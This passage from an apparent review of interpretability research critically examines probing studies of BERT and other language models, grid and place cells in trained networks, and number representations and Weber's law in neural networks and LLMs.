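Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) challenged the claim more directly in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* They pointed out that the pipeline was never a settled account of human language either. It draws partly on theories from the 1970s and 1980s in which people process sentences in separate stages, and proponents of those theories soon qualified them. Niu, Lu and Penn also found that one of the two measures, the expected layer, fits the pipeline order very well (a correlation of 0.93), while the other, the centre of gravity, fits it poorly (0.32). With eight tasks, a correlation that low could easily be chance.

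The expected layer may be misleading. In the example above, half of the improvement came at layer 1, yet the average is 4.5. Similarly, Niu and colleagues found that in the real data the largest improvement came in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in the first layer for six of them. The tasks about meaning have a high average because their scores also improve slightly across most of the later layers. The data therefore fit a pipeline no better than they fit a model that handles grammar and meaning in parallel throughout, with meaning spread more evenly across the layers.

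Niu and colleagues also built a probe that learns which layers and words to use, and trained it from 20 random starting points on ten other tasks. The layers it relied on had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the order of surface features, syntax and meaning. The correlation fell to 0.13 when they left out the surface features, such as sentence length. The lower figure is weaker evidence against the pipeline than it looks, because the tasks labelled as meaning include recognising a verb's tense and whether the subject is singular. These tasks are arguably grammar, as Niu and colleagues accept, and if so, the pipeline doesn't predict that they should come later. Their objection to the expected layer seems stronger.

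### Control tasks and random encoders

Another worry is that a probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving probes a task that has nothing to do with language. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags. If "dog" gets tag 17, then tag 17 is the right answer wherever "dog" appears. A probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

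The table gives their results for ELMo's first layer, in percent. The neural networks here have one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

| Task and type of probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies, neural network | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

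On parts of speech, the neural network is about as accurate as the linear probe (97.3% against 97.2%), but its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo because it can memorise almost any set of tags. On dependencies, the neural network learned an arbitrary rule slightly better than it learned English grammar. That comparison is a little unfair, because the control task had only three possible rules for each word (attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word), and choosing among them is probably easier than finding the right word in a long sentence.

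Control tasks also help explain why probes do so well on random networks. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a random layer, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the random one. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the random layer preserves the identity of each word, which the probe can use to memorise tags. Word identity is harder to extract from the trained layer, so the probe must be relying on something else there.

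Parts of speech are also easy to predict, because the word itself usually indicates its part of speech. Tenney and colleagues' probes got 89% of the tags right before any layer had combined information from different words. Dependencies require more context, and the trained network had a clearer advantage on them. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe reached 89.7% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 79.9% on the random layer.

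The control task tacitly assumes that the model being probed can't help with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* describes a probe that presents the task to the language model as a prompt. This probe scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the most selective. A pretrained model may be good at learning arbitrary associations between words and labels, in which case the control score reflects the model as well as the probe.

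The better recent control tasks test a particular rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Success depends partly on where in the reasoning the activation comes from, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on did better with the real labels than with shuffled ones.

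### Nonsense words

A highly selective probe hasn't merely memorised a label for each word, but it may still be inferring the grammar from the meaning. In "The dog chased the ball", anyone who knows what dogs and balls are can guess which one did the chasing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes high selectivity as a sign that the model genuinely encodes the property being probed, which is too strong a claim for grammar.

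Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, separated syntax from meaning by using nonsense words, as Lewis Carroll did in "Jabberwocky". They took English sentences with known syntax trees and replaced many of the nouns, verbs and adjectives with made-up words that had the right endings, which left the trees unchanged. They trained probes on the activations of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 for normal sentences, then tested the probes on the nonsense sentences. A probe that extracts only syntax should do equally well on both.

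Every probe did worse on the nonsense sentences. The accuracy of one type, which learns to recover the connections directly, fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. BERT still did 20.4 points better than simple word vectors combined with word positions.

The structural probe did worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by how well its distances correlated with the true ones. Their baseline ignored the words and gave every sentence the most typical tree for its length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell by 77%. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

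These results show that the probes rely partly on meaning, but they are much weaker evidence that BERT lacks syntax. The probes were not trained on nonsense words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say that a fair test of BERT would also train the probes on sentences containing them, but they did not have enough nonsense words to do this. A language model may also process made-up words poorly for reasons unrelated to grammar. But a 20-point lead on sentences with so little meaning is hard to explain unless BERT encodes something about their structure.

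### Removing a property from BERT

Even a perfect probe would be evidence only that a model encodes a property, not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* had already found that models encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from BERT's activations and measuring how well BERT could still predict words.

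They trained a linear classifier to detect the property and removed the directions it relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers on what was left until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. The table gives the results for the final layer of the smaller version of BERT, which has 768 dimensions.

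| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
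| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected the starts and ends of phrases fairly well (always guessing the most common label is right about 59% of the time), but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable relationship with the damage from removal, but with so few properties, only a strong relationship would be detectable.

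The results for parts of speech support the claim that BERT uses them. Removing the directions that encode the 12 basic parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 5. When Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct part of speech again and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered fully, so the drop was probably due to the missing parts of speech. The errors were also consistent with this explanation, as BERT began to replace grammatical words with nouns, verbs and adjectives, such as "rotate" for "and" and "final" for "a".

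Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependencies are important for word prediction, but this is much less convincing. Removing dependency information took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions reduced accuracy almost as much, so the experiment mainly shows that BERT can't predict words with 30 dimensions. Giving back the correct dependency types also did not fully restore accuracy.

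The finding about phrases comes from tests in which BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why its accuracy started at 94%. In training, the word is usually hidden. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect is small, but no longer zero. Removal also mattered more in the middle layers, so BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and merely retain them in the final one. The safest conclusion is that the final layer contains easily readable information that contributes little or nothing to the output.

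The same method gives further reason to doubt the pipeline. The pipeline puts parts of speech first, but when the word was visible, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, where accuracy fell by 41 points. Probes could read parts of speech easily from every layer, so how easily probes could read them was a poor guide to where the information mattered.

Any of these removals may erase more than the intended property, because the classifiers find whatever correlates with it. The removals also leave in place any information that a linear classifier can't detect.

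### Changing the parse

A stricter test is to change the grammatical information inside a model and check whether its output changes as predicted. In "I saw the man with the telescope", either the man has the telescope or I used it to see him. The two readings have different trees, because "with" depends on "man" in one and on "saw" in the other. *What if This Modified That?* (2021) adjusts a model's activations until a probe decodes a different tree from them, then runs the rest of the model on the altered activations. If the model uses the tree, its predictions should shift towards words that suit the new reading. The paper reports evidence of such shifts in some BERT-based models, which suggests that they use something like the distance between words in the tree.

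A shift towards one particular reading after activations are altered is better evidence of use than damage from ablation, because damage can have many causes, whereas such a shift is hard to produce by accident. This test is close to the one Harding proposed for misrepresentation, in which a researcher corrects a model's mistake by changing what the activation encodes. It still depends on the probe, since the altered activations may differ from natural ones in ways the probe doesn't detect.

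Newer work on larger models points the same way, but it mostly studies units and neurons rather than trees. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues found that different types of agreement recruit the same units, which is easier to explain if a model has some general machinery for agreement than if it has learned each pattern separately. Han and colleagues' patching experiments are stronger evidence of use, because neurons selected for one language task also mattered for others. However, a model could share neurons across tasks without computing a dependency tree. There is therefore good evidence that current models use some grammatical information, but much weaker evidence that they use the trees of any particular linguistic theory.

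### Predicting human descriptions of words

Similar problems arise when the theory concerns meaning. Psychologists have compiled feature norms, which are lists of properties that people associate with words. In the McRae norms, people list the features of everyday things, including the categories they belong to. In the Binder norms, each word has a score on each of 62 attributes. Researchers often train a regression to predict these features from a model's word vectors and treat success as evidence that the model has the corresponding knowledge.

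Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Explain't* that the high scores come mainly from the method and the structure of the datasets. They predicted three sets of norms from BERT's input vectors, which no layer has processed yet. They repeated the analysis with shuffled features, which kept little more than the number of features per word and the range of values. They also estimated the method's highest possible score by using it to predict each set of features from itself.

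| Norms | Real features | Highest possible | Shuffled features | Highest possible when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

(The Binder scores are rank correlations. The others measure how well the ten features that the regression ranks highest agree with the features people gave.)

Shuffling the features should remove any knowledge about the words, so a correlation of 0.30 with shuffled features is a serious warning. Anyone who assumed that chance was zero would have mistaken it for a modest success. Abdelhalim and colleagues write that shuffled features scored nearly as well as real ones, but in their own figures the real features scored at least 2.4 times as high in every case. The shuffled scores come closer to the real ones only as a share of the highest possible score (77%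 and 93% for the McRae norms).

Their other main test replaced the category each thing belongs to, such as "animal" for a dog, with a random one. The McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, and they conclude that the method is insensitive to meaning. But they left all the other features intact, and categories are presumably a small part of what people say about a dog, so we should expect a small drop even if the regression had picked up real knowledge. The test does show that the overall score can't support a claim specifically about categories, because a regression trained on false categories scores almost as well.

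## Grid cells and other spatial cells in trained networks

Part of the match that researchers report can come from the probe's labels. When researchers train the network themselves, part of the match can also come from their choice of training task. The best-documented example involves the neurons that animals use to track their location.

### Grid cells and path integration

Several kinds of neuron in rats and mice respond to the animal's location or orientation. Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire when the animal is in one or a few particular spots. Head-direction cells fire when it faces a particular direction, and border cells fire when it is near a wall. Grid cells, in the nearby medial entorhinal cortex, fire at many spots that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor.

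Grid cells come in groups called modules. The cells in a module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, each shifted by a different amount. A rat has only a few modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next.

The leading theory is that grid cells support path integration, which means keeping track of your position from your own movements, as when crossing a dark room. In a corridor with 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11, an animal with one place cell per position needs 12 cells. A grid-like code could instead use two modules, one with three cells that repeats every three positions and one with four cells that repeats every four. If the cells in each module are numbered from 0, the active cells at position 7 are cell 1 in the module of three (7 divided by 3 leaves 1) and cell 3 in the module of four (7 divided by 4 leaves 3). No other position in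 the corridor has this combination, so seven cells are enough. One step forward moves the activity in each module on by one cell, to 2 and 0, which is the code for position 8. The same rule works everywhere because the cells in a module are shifted copies of one another.

In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) consider the evidence for this theory strong. In one experiment on mice, removing a type of receptor from this part of the brain disrupted the grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration. Recordings also suggest that grid cells connect to one another through cells that respond to movement direction, in the shifted pattern that such an update would need.

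### Networks trained to keep track of position

If grid cells are a good solution to path integration, a network trained on path integration might develop them too. Researchers test this by simulating an animal that wanders around a square box. A recurrent network (one that carries its activations over from the previous step) receives the animal's velocity at each step and is trained to output the animal's position. The researchers then plot each unit's average activity at each location in the box, as they would for a neuron.

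Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, reported grid-like units in trained recurrent networks. That year, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in *Nature* that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Results like these seemed to show what grid cells are for, and that a network could arrive at the brain's solution without anyone building it in.

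*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) found that neither Cueva and Wei's network nor Banino's matched real grid cells very closely. Cueva and Wei's lattices were square. The units in Banino's network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. When the simulated animal walked past the point where a wall had been, most of these units froze at their last values, whereas real grid cells keep firing in a spatial pattern.

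Sorscher and colleagues got much better hexagonal patterns by training their networks instead to output the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds most strongly at its own spot. They found the same pattern in three very different architectures.

| Simulated place cells | Activity of the network's units | Lattice |
|---|---|---|
| Broad bump of activity | Positive or negative | Square |
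| Bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition | Positive or negative | Irregular |
| Bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition | Never negative | Hexagonal |

Their theory explains why. A network that must reproduce the place cells' activity does best if its units capture the largest components of that activity. When the place cells all have the same shape and cover the floor evenly, these components are waves across the floor. The ring of inhibition makes waves of one wavelength the strongest, but they can run in any direction, so many combinations are equally good. Among these, the ban on negative activity favours three waves whose directions differ by 120 degrees, which add up to a hexagonal lattice.

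The stable activity patterns of the trained network also lay on a doughnut-shaped surface, as those of real grid cells do. This is weak additional evidence, because we would expect that shape from any module of shifted lattices.

### The "No Free Lunch" study

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) asked how likely a network trained on path integration is to develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, activation functions, optimizers, targets and random seeds. A network passed the path integration test if its average error was below 10 cm in a box 2.2 m wide. It passed the grid test if at least one unit scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of hexagonal symmetry. Some units with a non-repeating triangular pattern also score high on this measure, so it overstates the number of grid cells. The researchers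 also concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

Most networks learned to path-integrate, but few developed grid-like units, even under these generous rules. Whether grid-like units appeared depended on the target, the form in which the network had to report its position.

| Target | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| x and y coordinates | No |
| Distance and angle | No |
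| Place cells with a simple bump | No |
| Place cells with a ring of inhibition (difference of Gaussians) | Very rarely |
| Place cells with a ring of inhibition (difference of softmaxes) | Yes, with suitable settings |

The last two targets look alike. In a difference of Gaussians, a place cell's activity at distance d from its preferred spot is

p(d) = α_E exp(−d² / 2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−d² / 2σ_I²)

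The first term is a bump of height α_E and width σ_E. The second subtracts a wider bump, which pushes the activity below zero in a ring around the centre. A single bump has no preferred wavelength, because its strongest component is a constant. Subtracting the wider bump can remove that constant and leave a band of waves, but only if the two bumps have nearly equal volumes. In two dimensions, doubling a bump's width at the same height quadruples its volume, so if the second bump is twice as wide, the first must be about four times as tall. A difference of softmaxes scales both bumps to the same total, so the constant cancels automatically.

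According to Schaeffer and colleagues, several earlier papers described bumps of equal height, but their code used softmaxes. Networks trained on equal heights did not develop grids. A dense search covered settings that the theory allows, with heights similar to those the softmaxes produce. Only one of its 1,086 runs, with a height ratio of about 3.6, did better than the softmax networks. Two other runs with the same settings but different random seeds failed.

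Even the successful networks lacked important properties of real grid cells. They almost always had a single module, and its spacing depended on the width the researchers chose for the bumps, so the networks don't predict the spacing found in animals. Real place cells also respond over areas of different sizes, and many respond in more than one area. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells these properties, the networks tracked position just as accurately but no longer developed grids. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, concluded that grid cells in the brain probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

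These results make it hard to attribute the hexagonal patterns to path integration, because the patterns should then appear with most training targets. If the target produces them instead, they should also appear in networks that don't path-integrate. Sorscher and colleagues tested three architectures, and the one that never receives velocity input developed hexagonal lattices as readily as the other two.

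An earlier study had used regression to predict recordings from the medial entorhinal cortex of mice from the activity of path-integrating networks, and the predictions were nearly as good as those based on other mice. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the regression succeeded simply because the networks' activity was more varied. They measured this variation with the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one of the main directions of the activity. The ratio is 4 when the activity varies equally along four directions and 1 when it varies along only one. Networks with higher ratios did predict the recordings better. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that a correlation like this is only preliminary evidence, but two other groups soon found the same relationship for vision in macaques and hearing in humans.

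### The reply and what remains in dispute

Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) describes the reply and answers it. By that paper's account, Sorscher and colleagues treated "No Free Lunch" as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning, and argued that the unified theory already explained when grids would and would not appear. They also offered new code in which simple bumps produced square lattices, and showed that softmax targets worked for a range of widths.

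Schaeffer and colleagues respond that they object to choosing a target that produces grids and then presenting the grids as a consequence of path integration, not to fine-tuning as such. They found that the new code relied on a more elaborate network that randomly switched off half of certain units during training. Reducing this proportion, lowering the learning rate or changing the optimizer removed the lattices without harming path integration. The reply's tests used bump widths between 11 and 13 cm. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested widths between 8 and 20 cm, grids still appeared at some widths and not at others, even in networks as large as those in the reply.

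They also complain that the 2023 paper leaves the special target out of its highlights, summary and introduction. This is mostly fair, although a short description on the paper's first page calls the ring of inhibition essential. Both sides therefore accept that the target matters a great deal, but they disagree about whether it is a reasonable assumption about the brain and how reliably it produces grids.

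In their review, Dorrell and Whittington argue that sensitivity to settings doesn't rule out these models, since the brain could use the right settings. They consider the ring of inhibition a more serious problem, because simple bumps fit real place cells better. They also argue, though, that path integration matters, which a reader of "No Free Lunch" could easily overlook. Without it, these targets produce lattices in two orientations 30 degrees apart, unlike those recorded in animals. Adding path integration aligns the lattices, as in a real module. They conclude that grid cells are the most efficient code for position that also allows path integration, given biological limits such as firing rates that can't be negative.

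Later work by Schaeffer and colleagues fits this conclusion. They trained networks to path-integrate and to keep the codes for different positions well separated, without simulated place cells as targets, and obtained several modules. Path integration may therefore be one of several ingredients, a weaker claim than the original.

*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) reports that hexagonal patterns form spontaneously in a network that learns to predict its own future sensory state from its movements. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a single network that develops both grid and place cells when it learns to predict what it will sense next. Each unit either only excites or only inhibits others, like most real neurons. Connecting two existing networks, one with grid cells and one with place cells, did not work. Results like these show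 that prediction can produce grids, but "No Free Lunch" raises the question of how many similar networks would fail to develop them.

How grid cells develop in an animal is a separate question, and Sorscher and colleagues say their training procedure isn't meant to answer it. According to *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* (2026), the doughnut-shaped activity appears in rat pups ten days after birth, before they open their eyes or explore. A rat therefore doesn't need to practise navigation to develop this structure, though evolution may still have favoured it because it helps with navigation.

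### Spatial cells in networks that recognise objects

Networks that have never learned to navigate can also contain units resembling spatial cells. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo and colleagues tested three kinds of network designed to recognise objects in photographs, including the older VGG-16. They simulated a laboratory room and recorded what an agent would see from 289 positions, facing in 24 directions at each. They fed these images to the networks and trained linear regressions to predict the agent's position, its direction and its distance from the nearest wall.

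The regressions, trained on images from 30% of the positions, did much better than chance on the rest. They also did much better than chance with untrained networks, although they did somewhat worse with the untrained VGG-16 than with the trained one. The regressions probably succeeded because neighbouring positions give similar views, and even a random network preserves some of that similarity.

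Many units in VGG-16 also met the criteria neuroscientists use to identify place, head-direction and border cells, and so did some units in untrained networks. These cell types can therefore appear without training on a spatial task, or without any training. *Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks* proposes random networks as an explanation of how real place cells behave.

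Reviewers for the journal *eLife* objected to Luo and colleagues' conclusions. One noted that the analysis leaves out grid cells, so the study doesn't directly address the dispute over them. Another pointed out that real spatial cells keep working in the dark, when a network that relies on images would have no useful input. A third argued that the network's units only loosely resembled spatial cells in the brain. Most of the units responded to combinations of position and direction, and the "border cells" seemed to respond to the sight of a wall from a particular angle. In the brain, many border cells fire near a wall whichever way the animal faces.

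Luo and colleagues answer that they offer their networks as a null model that claims about special cell types should beat, not as a model of the brain. This is a good use of the untrained control, but as the third reviewer says, it counts against real place cells only if they do no better than the networks, and Luo and colleagues did not compare the two. Real cells that work in the dark, or respond to a wall from every angle, would probably pass tests that these units fail.

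### Removing the spatial cells

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the spatial units matter. They ranked units by how strongly they resembled a spatial cell type, such as place cells, left out the highest-ranked ones, and trained a new regression on the rest. Even when they left out a large proportion, the new regression predicted position almost as well as the original. Leaving out the same number of random units had a similar effect. Accuracy fell more when they left out the units that the original regression had weighted most heavily, but some information about position remained.

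Information about position is therefore spread widely through these networks, and a unit that looks like a place cell is no more useful for predicting position than a random one. But the test can't show that a system that relies on such units would work without them. Suppose unit A's activation is the agent's position x, and unit B's is 2x. A regression that uses only A predicts position perfectly and fails completely if we remove A. A new regression can use B/2 instead and lose nothing. Luo and colleagues trained a new regression after each removal, so they measured whether other units carried the same information. Such redundancy complicates ablation generally. These networks also don't use position for anything, since their task is to name objects. The third reviewer suggested a better test, which is to remove the spatial cells from a network that navigates.

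Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies in which standard recurrent networks could still path-integrate without their grid cells. Path integration seemed to depend on other units, whose activity forms parallel bands across the floor. A 2025 analysis by Tianhao Chu and others explains that the network splits the two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones and uses a group of band-like units to track movement along each direction. It then builds the grid cells from the bands because the training target rewards grids.

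This is much stronger evidence than the removals in the vision networks, because it concerns the task the network was trained on and comes with an explanation of how the network performs that task without its grid cells. In the standard model of the brain, by contrast, grid cells are an essential part of the circuit that updates position. Disrupting them in mice impaired path integration. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the brain and these networks seem to path-integrate by fundamentally different mechanisms, even though both contain hexagonal grid cells.

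## Number representations and how models add

Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have studied how people judge quantities, and their best-known result is an exact formula that researchers can compare with a network's activations. Researchers have also worked out in some detail how language models add. The two lines of work have led to quite different accounts of how a model represents a number.

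### Weber's law and the mental number line

According to Weber's law, the smallest difference people can notice between two stimuli is proportional to the size of the stimuli: ΔS / S = k, where k is called the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can just tell 20 dots from 24, or 100 dots from 120, but can't tell 100 from 104 without counting.

A common explanation is that people represent quantities on a mental number line with logarithmic spacing. Distance on the line depends on the ratio between two numbers, because log 24 − log 20 = log(24/20), so 1 and 2 are as far apart as 50 and 100. In 1967, Moyer and Landauer found a related effect with written digits, where people pick the larger of two digits faster when the digits are further apart in value. Young children and adults with little schooling tend to space numbers logarithmically when they place them along a line,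 and schooling makes the spacing more even.

Monkeys have neurons that fit this account. Each "number neuron" fires most for a preferred number of items and less as the number moves away from it. Neurons that prefer larger numbers respond to a wider range, but the width of that range is roughly constant on a logarithmic scale. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* reviews a competing account, summation coding, in which a neuron's activity rises or falls with the number of items. The brain may contain both kinds of neuron, so a network with number neurons matches only one of two plausible theories.

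### Number neurons in networks that recognise objects

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a network to classify photographs and then showed it 336 pictures of dots. The pictures covered 16 numbers between 1 and 30 in three styles, with seven pictures of each combination. The styles helped to separate number from appearance, for example by keeping the total area of the dots the same in one style however many there were. A unit counted as number-selective if its activity differed significantly between numbers (p < 0.01) and showed no significant effect of style, alone or in combination with number.

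Of the 37,632 units in the last layer, 3,601 (9.6%) passed. Their response curves looked much like those of monkey neurons and had a near-constant width on a logarithmic scale. The researchers trained a small second network to judge, from these units alone, whether two pictures had the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Like people and animals, it made more errors when the numbers were close together or large. But the second network is in effect a probe, and the original network never had to judge number.

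Untrained networks soon produced the same result. In an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), Kim and colleagues reported number-selective units in a network made by shuffling the weights of AlexNet, an older object-recognition network. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated Nasr and colleagues' test on a network with random weights. 12.8% of its units passed, more than in the trained network, and their response curves also resembled those of monkeys.

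Nasr and Nieder, in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, treat this as a sign that a visual system's basic design is enough to produce a number sense, which would help explain why newborn animals have one, while Zhang and Wu conclude that the test does not work. On either view, as with the spatial cells in untrained networks, the units are not evidence that a network acquires a number sense by learning to recognise objects.

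### How the test selects false number neurons

Zhang and Wu blame the small number of pictures. When they used 20 pictures per combination instead of 7, the share of number-selective units in the trained network fell from 9.6% to about 2%. With 80 pictures, it fell to zero.

Any test of this kind will select some units by accident. With a threshold of p < 0.01, a unit that ignores number completely still has a 1% chance of showing a "significant" effect of number. If all 37,632 units ignored it, we would expect

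37,632 × 0.01 ≈ 376

of them to show the effect anyway, and nearly all of these would pass the rest of the test. Each would also have a "preferred number", because random activity has to be highest somewhere. A researcher who grouped the units by preferred number and averaged their activity would get a curve with a peak in the right place for every group. Screening a large network can therefore yield hundreds of number neurons from pure noise.

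However, 376 is about a tenth of 3,601, so accidents of this kind can't explain most of the original finding. They can't explain the fall to zero either, because the 1% rate doesn't depend on the number of pictures. Noise would also produce isolated peaks, whereas the units' activity falls off gradually on both sides of each peak.

The other half of the test is a more likely cause, because it treats the lack of a significant effect of style as evidence that style doesn't matter. Suppose a unit's average activity differs between two of the styles by 0.3 standard deviations. With 7 pictures per combination, there are 7 × 16 = 112 pictures in each style, and the standard error of the difference is √(2/112), or about 0.13. The expected difference is then about 2.2 standard errors, short of the 2.6 needed for significance, so the unit will probably pass. With 80 pictures per combination, there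 are 1,280 in each style and the expected difference is 7.6 standard errors, so the same unit will almost certainly fail.

The test can therefore miss the influence of a picture's appearance when the sample is small, and reject a unit for an influence too slight to matter when the sample is large. So the fall to zero doesn't prove that no unit responds mainly to number. It is still damaging, because units can pass the test even with many pictures. Zhang and Wu trained another network specifically to report the number of dots, and about 60% of its units passed with 100 pictures per combination. Even that network hadn't learned number in the abstract, since its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2% when the dots varied in size by 50% more than in training. It would be more informative to measure how much of each unit's activity depends on number, using pictures that weren't used to select the unit.

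Nasr and Nieder later went beyond measuring response curves and reported that removing the units tuned to empty pictures specifically impaired the network's judgement of zero.

### A compressed number line in language models

Language models receive numbers as symbols, but their activations can still be compared with the human number line. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) gave six models numbers from groups centred near 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. They found the axis along which the activations varied most and placed each number on it.

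They then tested whether the numbers were in the right order and how the gaps between groups grew. On an evenly spaced line, the gap between 100 and 1,000 is ten times the gap between 10 and 100, so the gap ratio is 10. On a logarithmic line, the gaps are equal, so the ratio is 1. A ratio below 1 means the spacing is even more compressed than on a logarithmic line.

As a control, the researchers repeated the analysis with strings of random letters about as long as the numbers. The table gives the results for the layer where the main axis captured the most variation. An order score of 1 means perfect order.

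| Model | Order, numbers | Gap ratio, numbers | Order, letters | Gap ratio, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Five of the six models put the numbers in nearly the right order, and all the gap ratios are much closer to 1 than to 10. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that language models may encode numbers in a compressed way, much as humans do.

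The letters give some reason for doubt, because in Pythia and Mistral, meaningless strings also fell into order with compressed spacing, presumably because the main axis tracked their length. Length is a serious rival explanation for the number results too, since the number of digits in a number is roughly its logarithm. A model that registered only the length of each number would seem to have a logarithmic number line. The result also depends on the choice of axis. When the researchers fitted the axis to the numbers' actual values, the gap ratios rose to between 1.15 and 14.87. They argue that fitting distorts the natural spacing, which is fair, but the axis with the most variation needn't be the one the model uses.

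*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) deals with the length problem more thoroughly. Cacioli measured the distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, mainly in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. At the best layers in Llama, logarithmic spacing explained 83–88% of the variation in distance, while even spacing explained 14–32%. The difference in logarithm also explained far more of the variation than the difference in digit count (55–63% against 8–15%). Nouns matched to the numbers for frequency showed no similar gradient. These models do seem to have a compressed number line that length only partly explains.

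Cacioli then tested whether the models behave as Weber's law predicts, with questions such as whether "three dozen" is more than "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger quantity was 1.05 times the smaller to 89% when it was three times the smaller. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, although the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral had the same kind of number line, but its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the quantities than on their ratio. Both models spaced durations and distances roughly logarithmically, yet did no better than chance at comparing them. This failure is hard to interpret because the questions mixed units, and a model might have been unable to convert days into years.

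The number line was clearest in the later layers, but intervening there had little effect. At layer 5 of Llama, pushing the activations along the direction for magnitude changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as pushing them in a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random direction. The difference was smaller in Mistral (2.9 times against 2.3). The magnitude direction is also uncertain, since a probe with 4,096 dimensions can fit 26 numbers perfectly in many ways. Even so, the results give little reason to think that the layers with the most human-like representations are the ones that compare the numbers.

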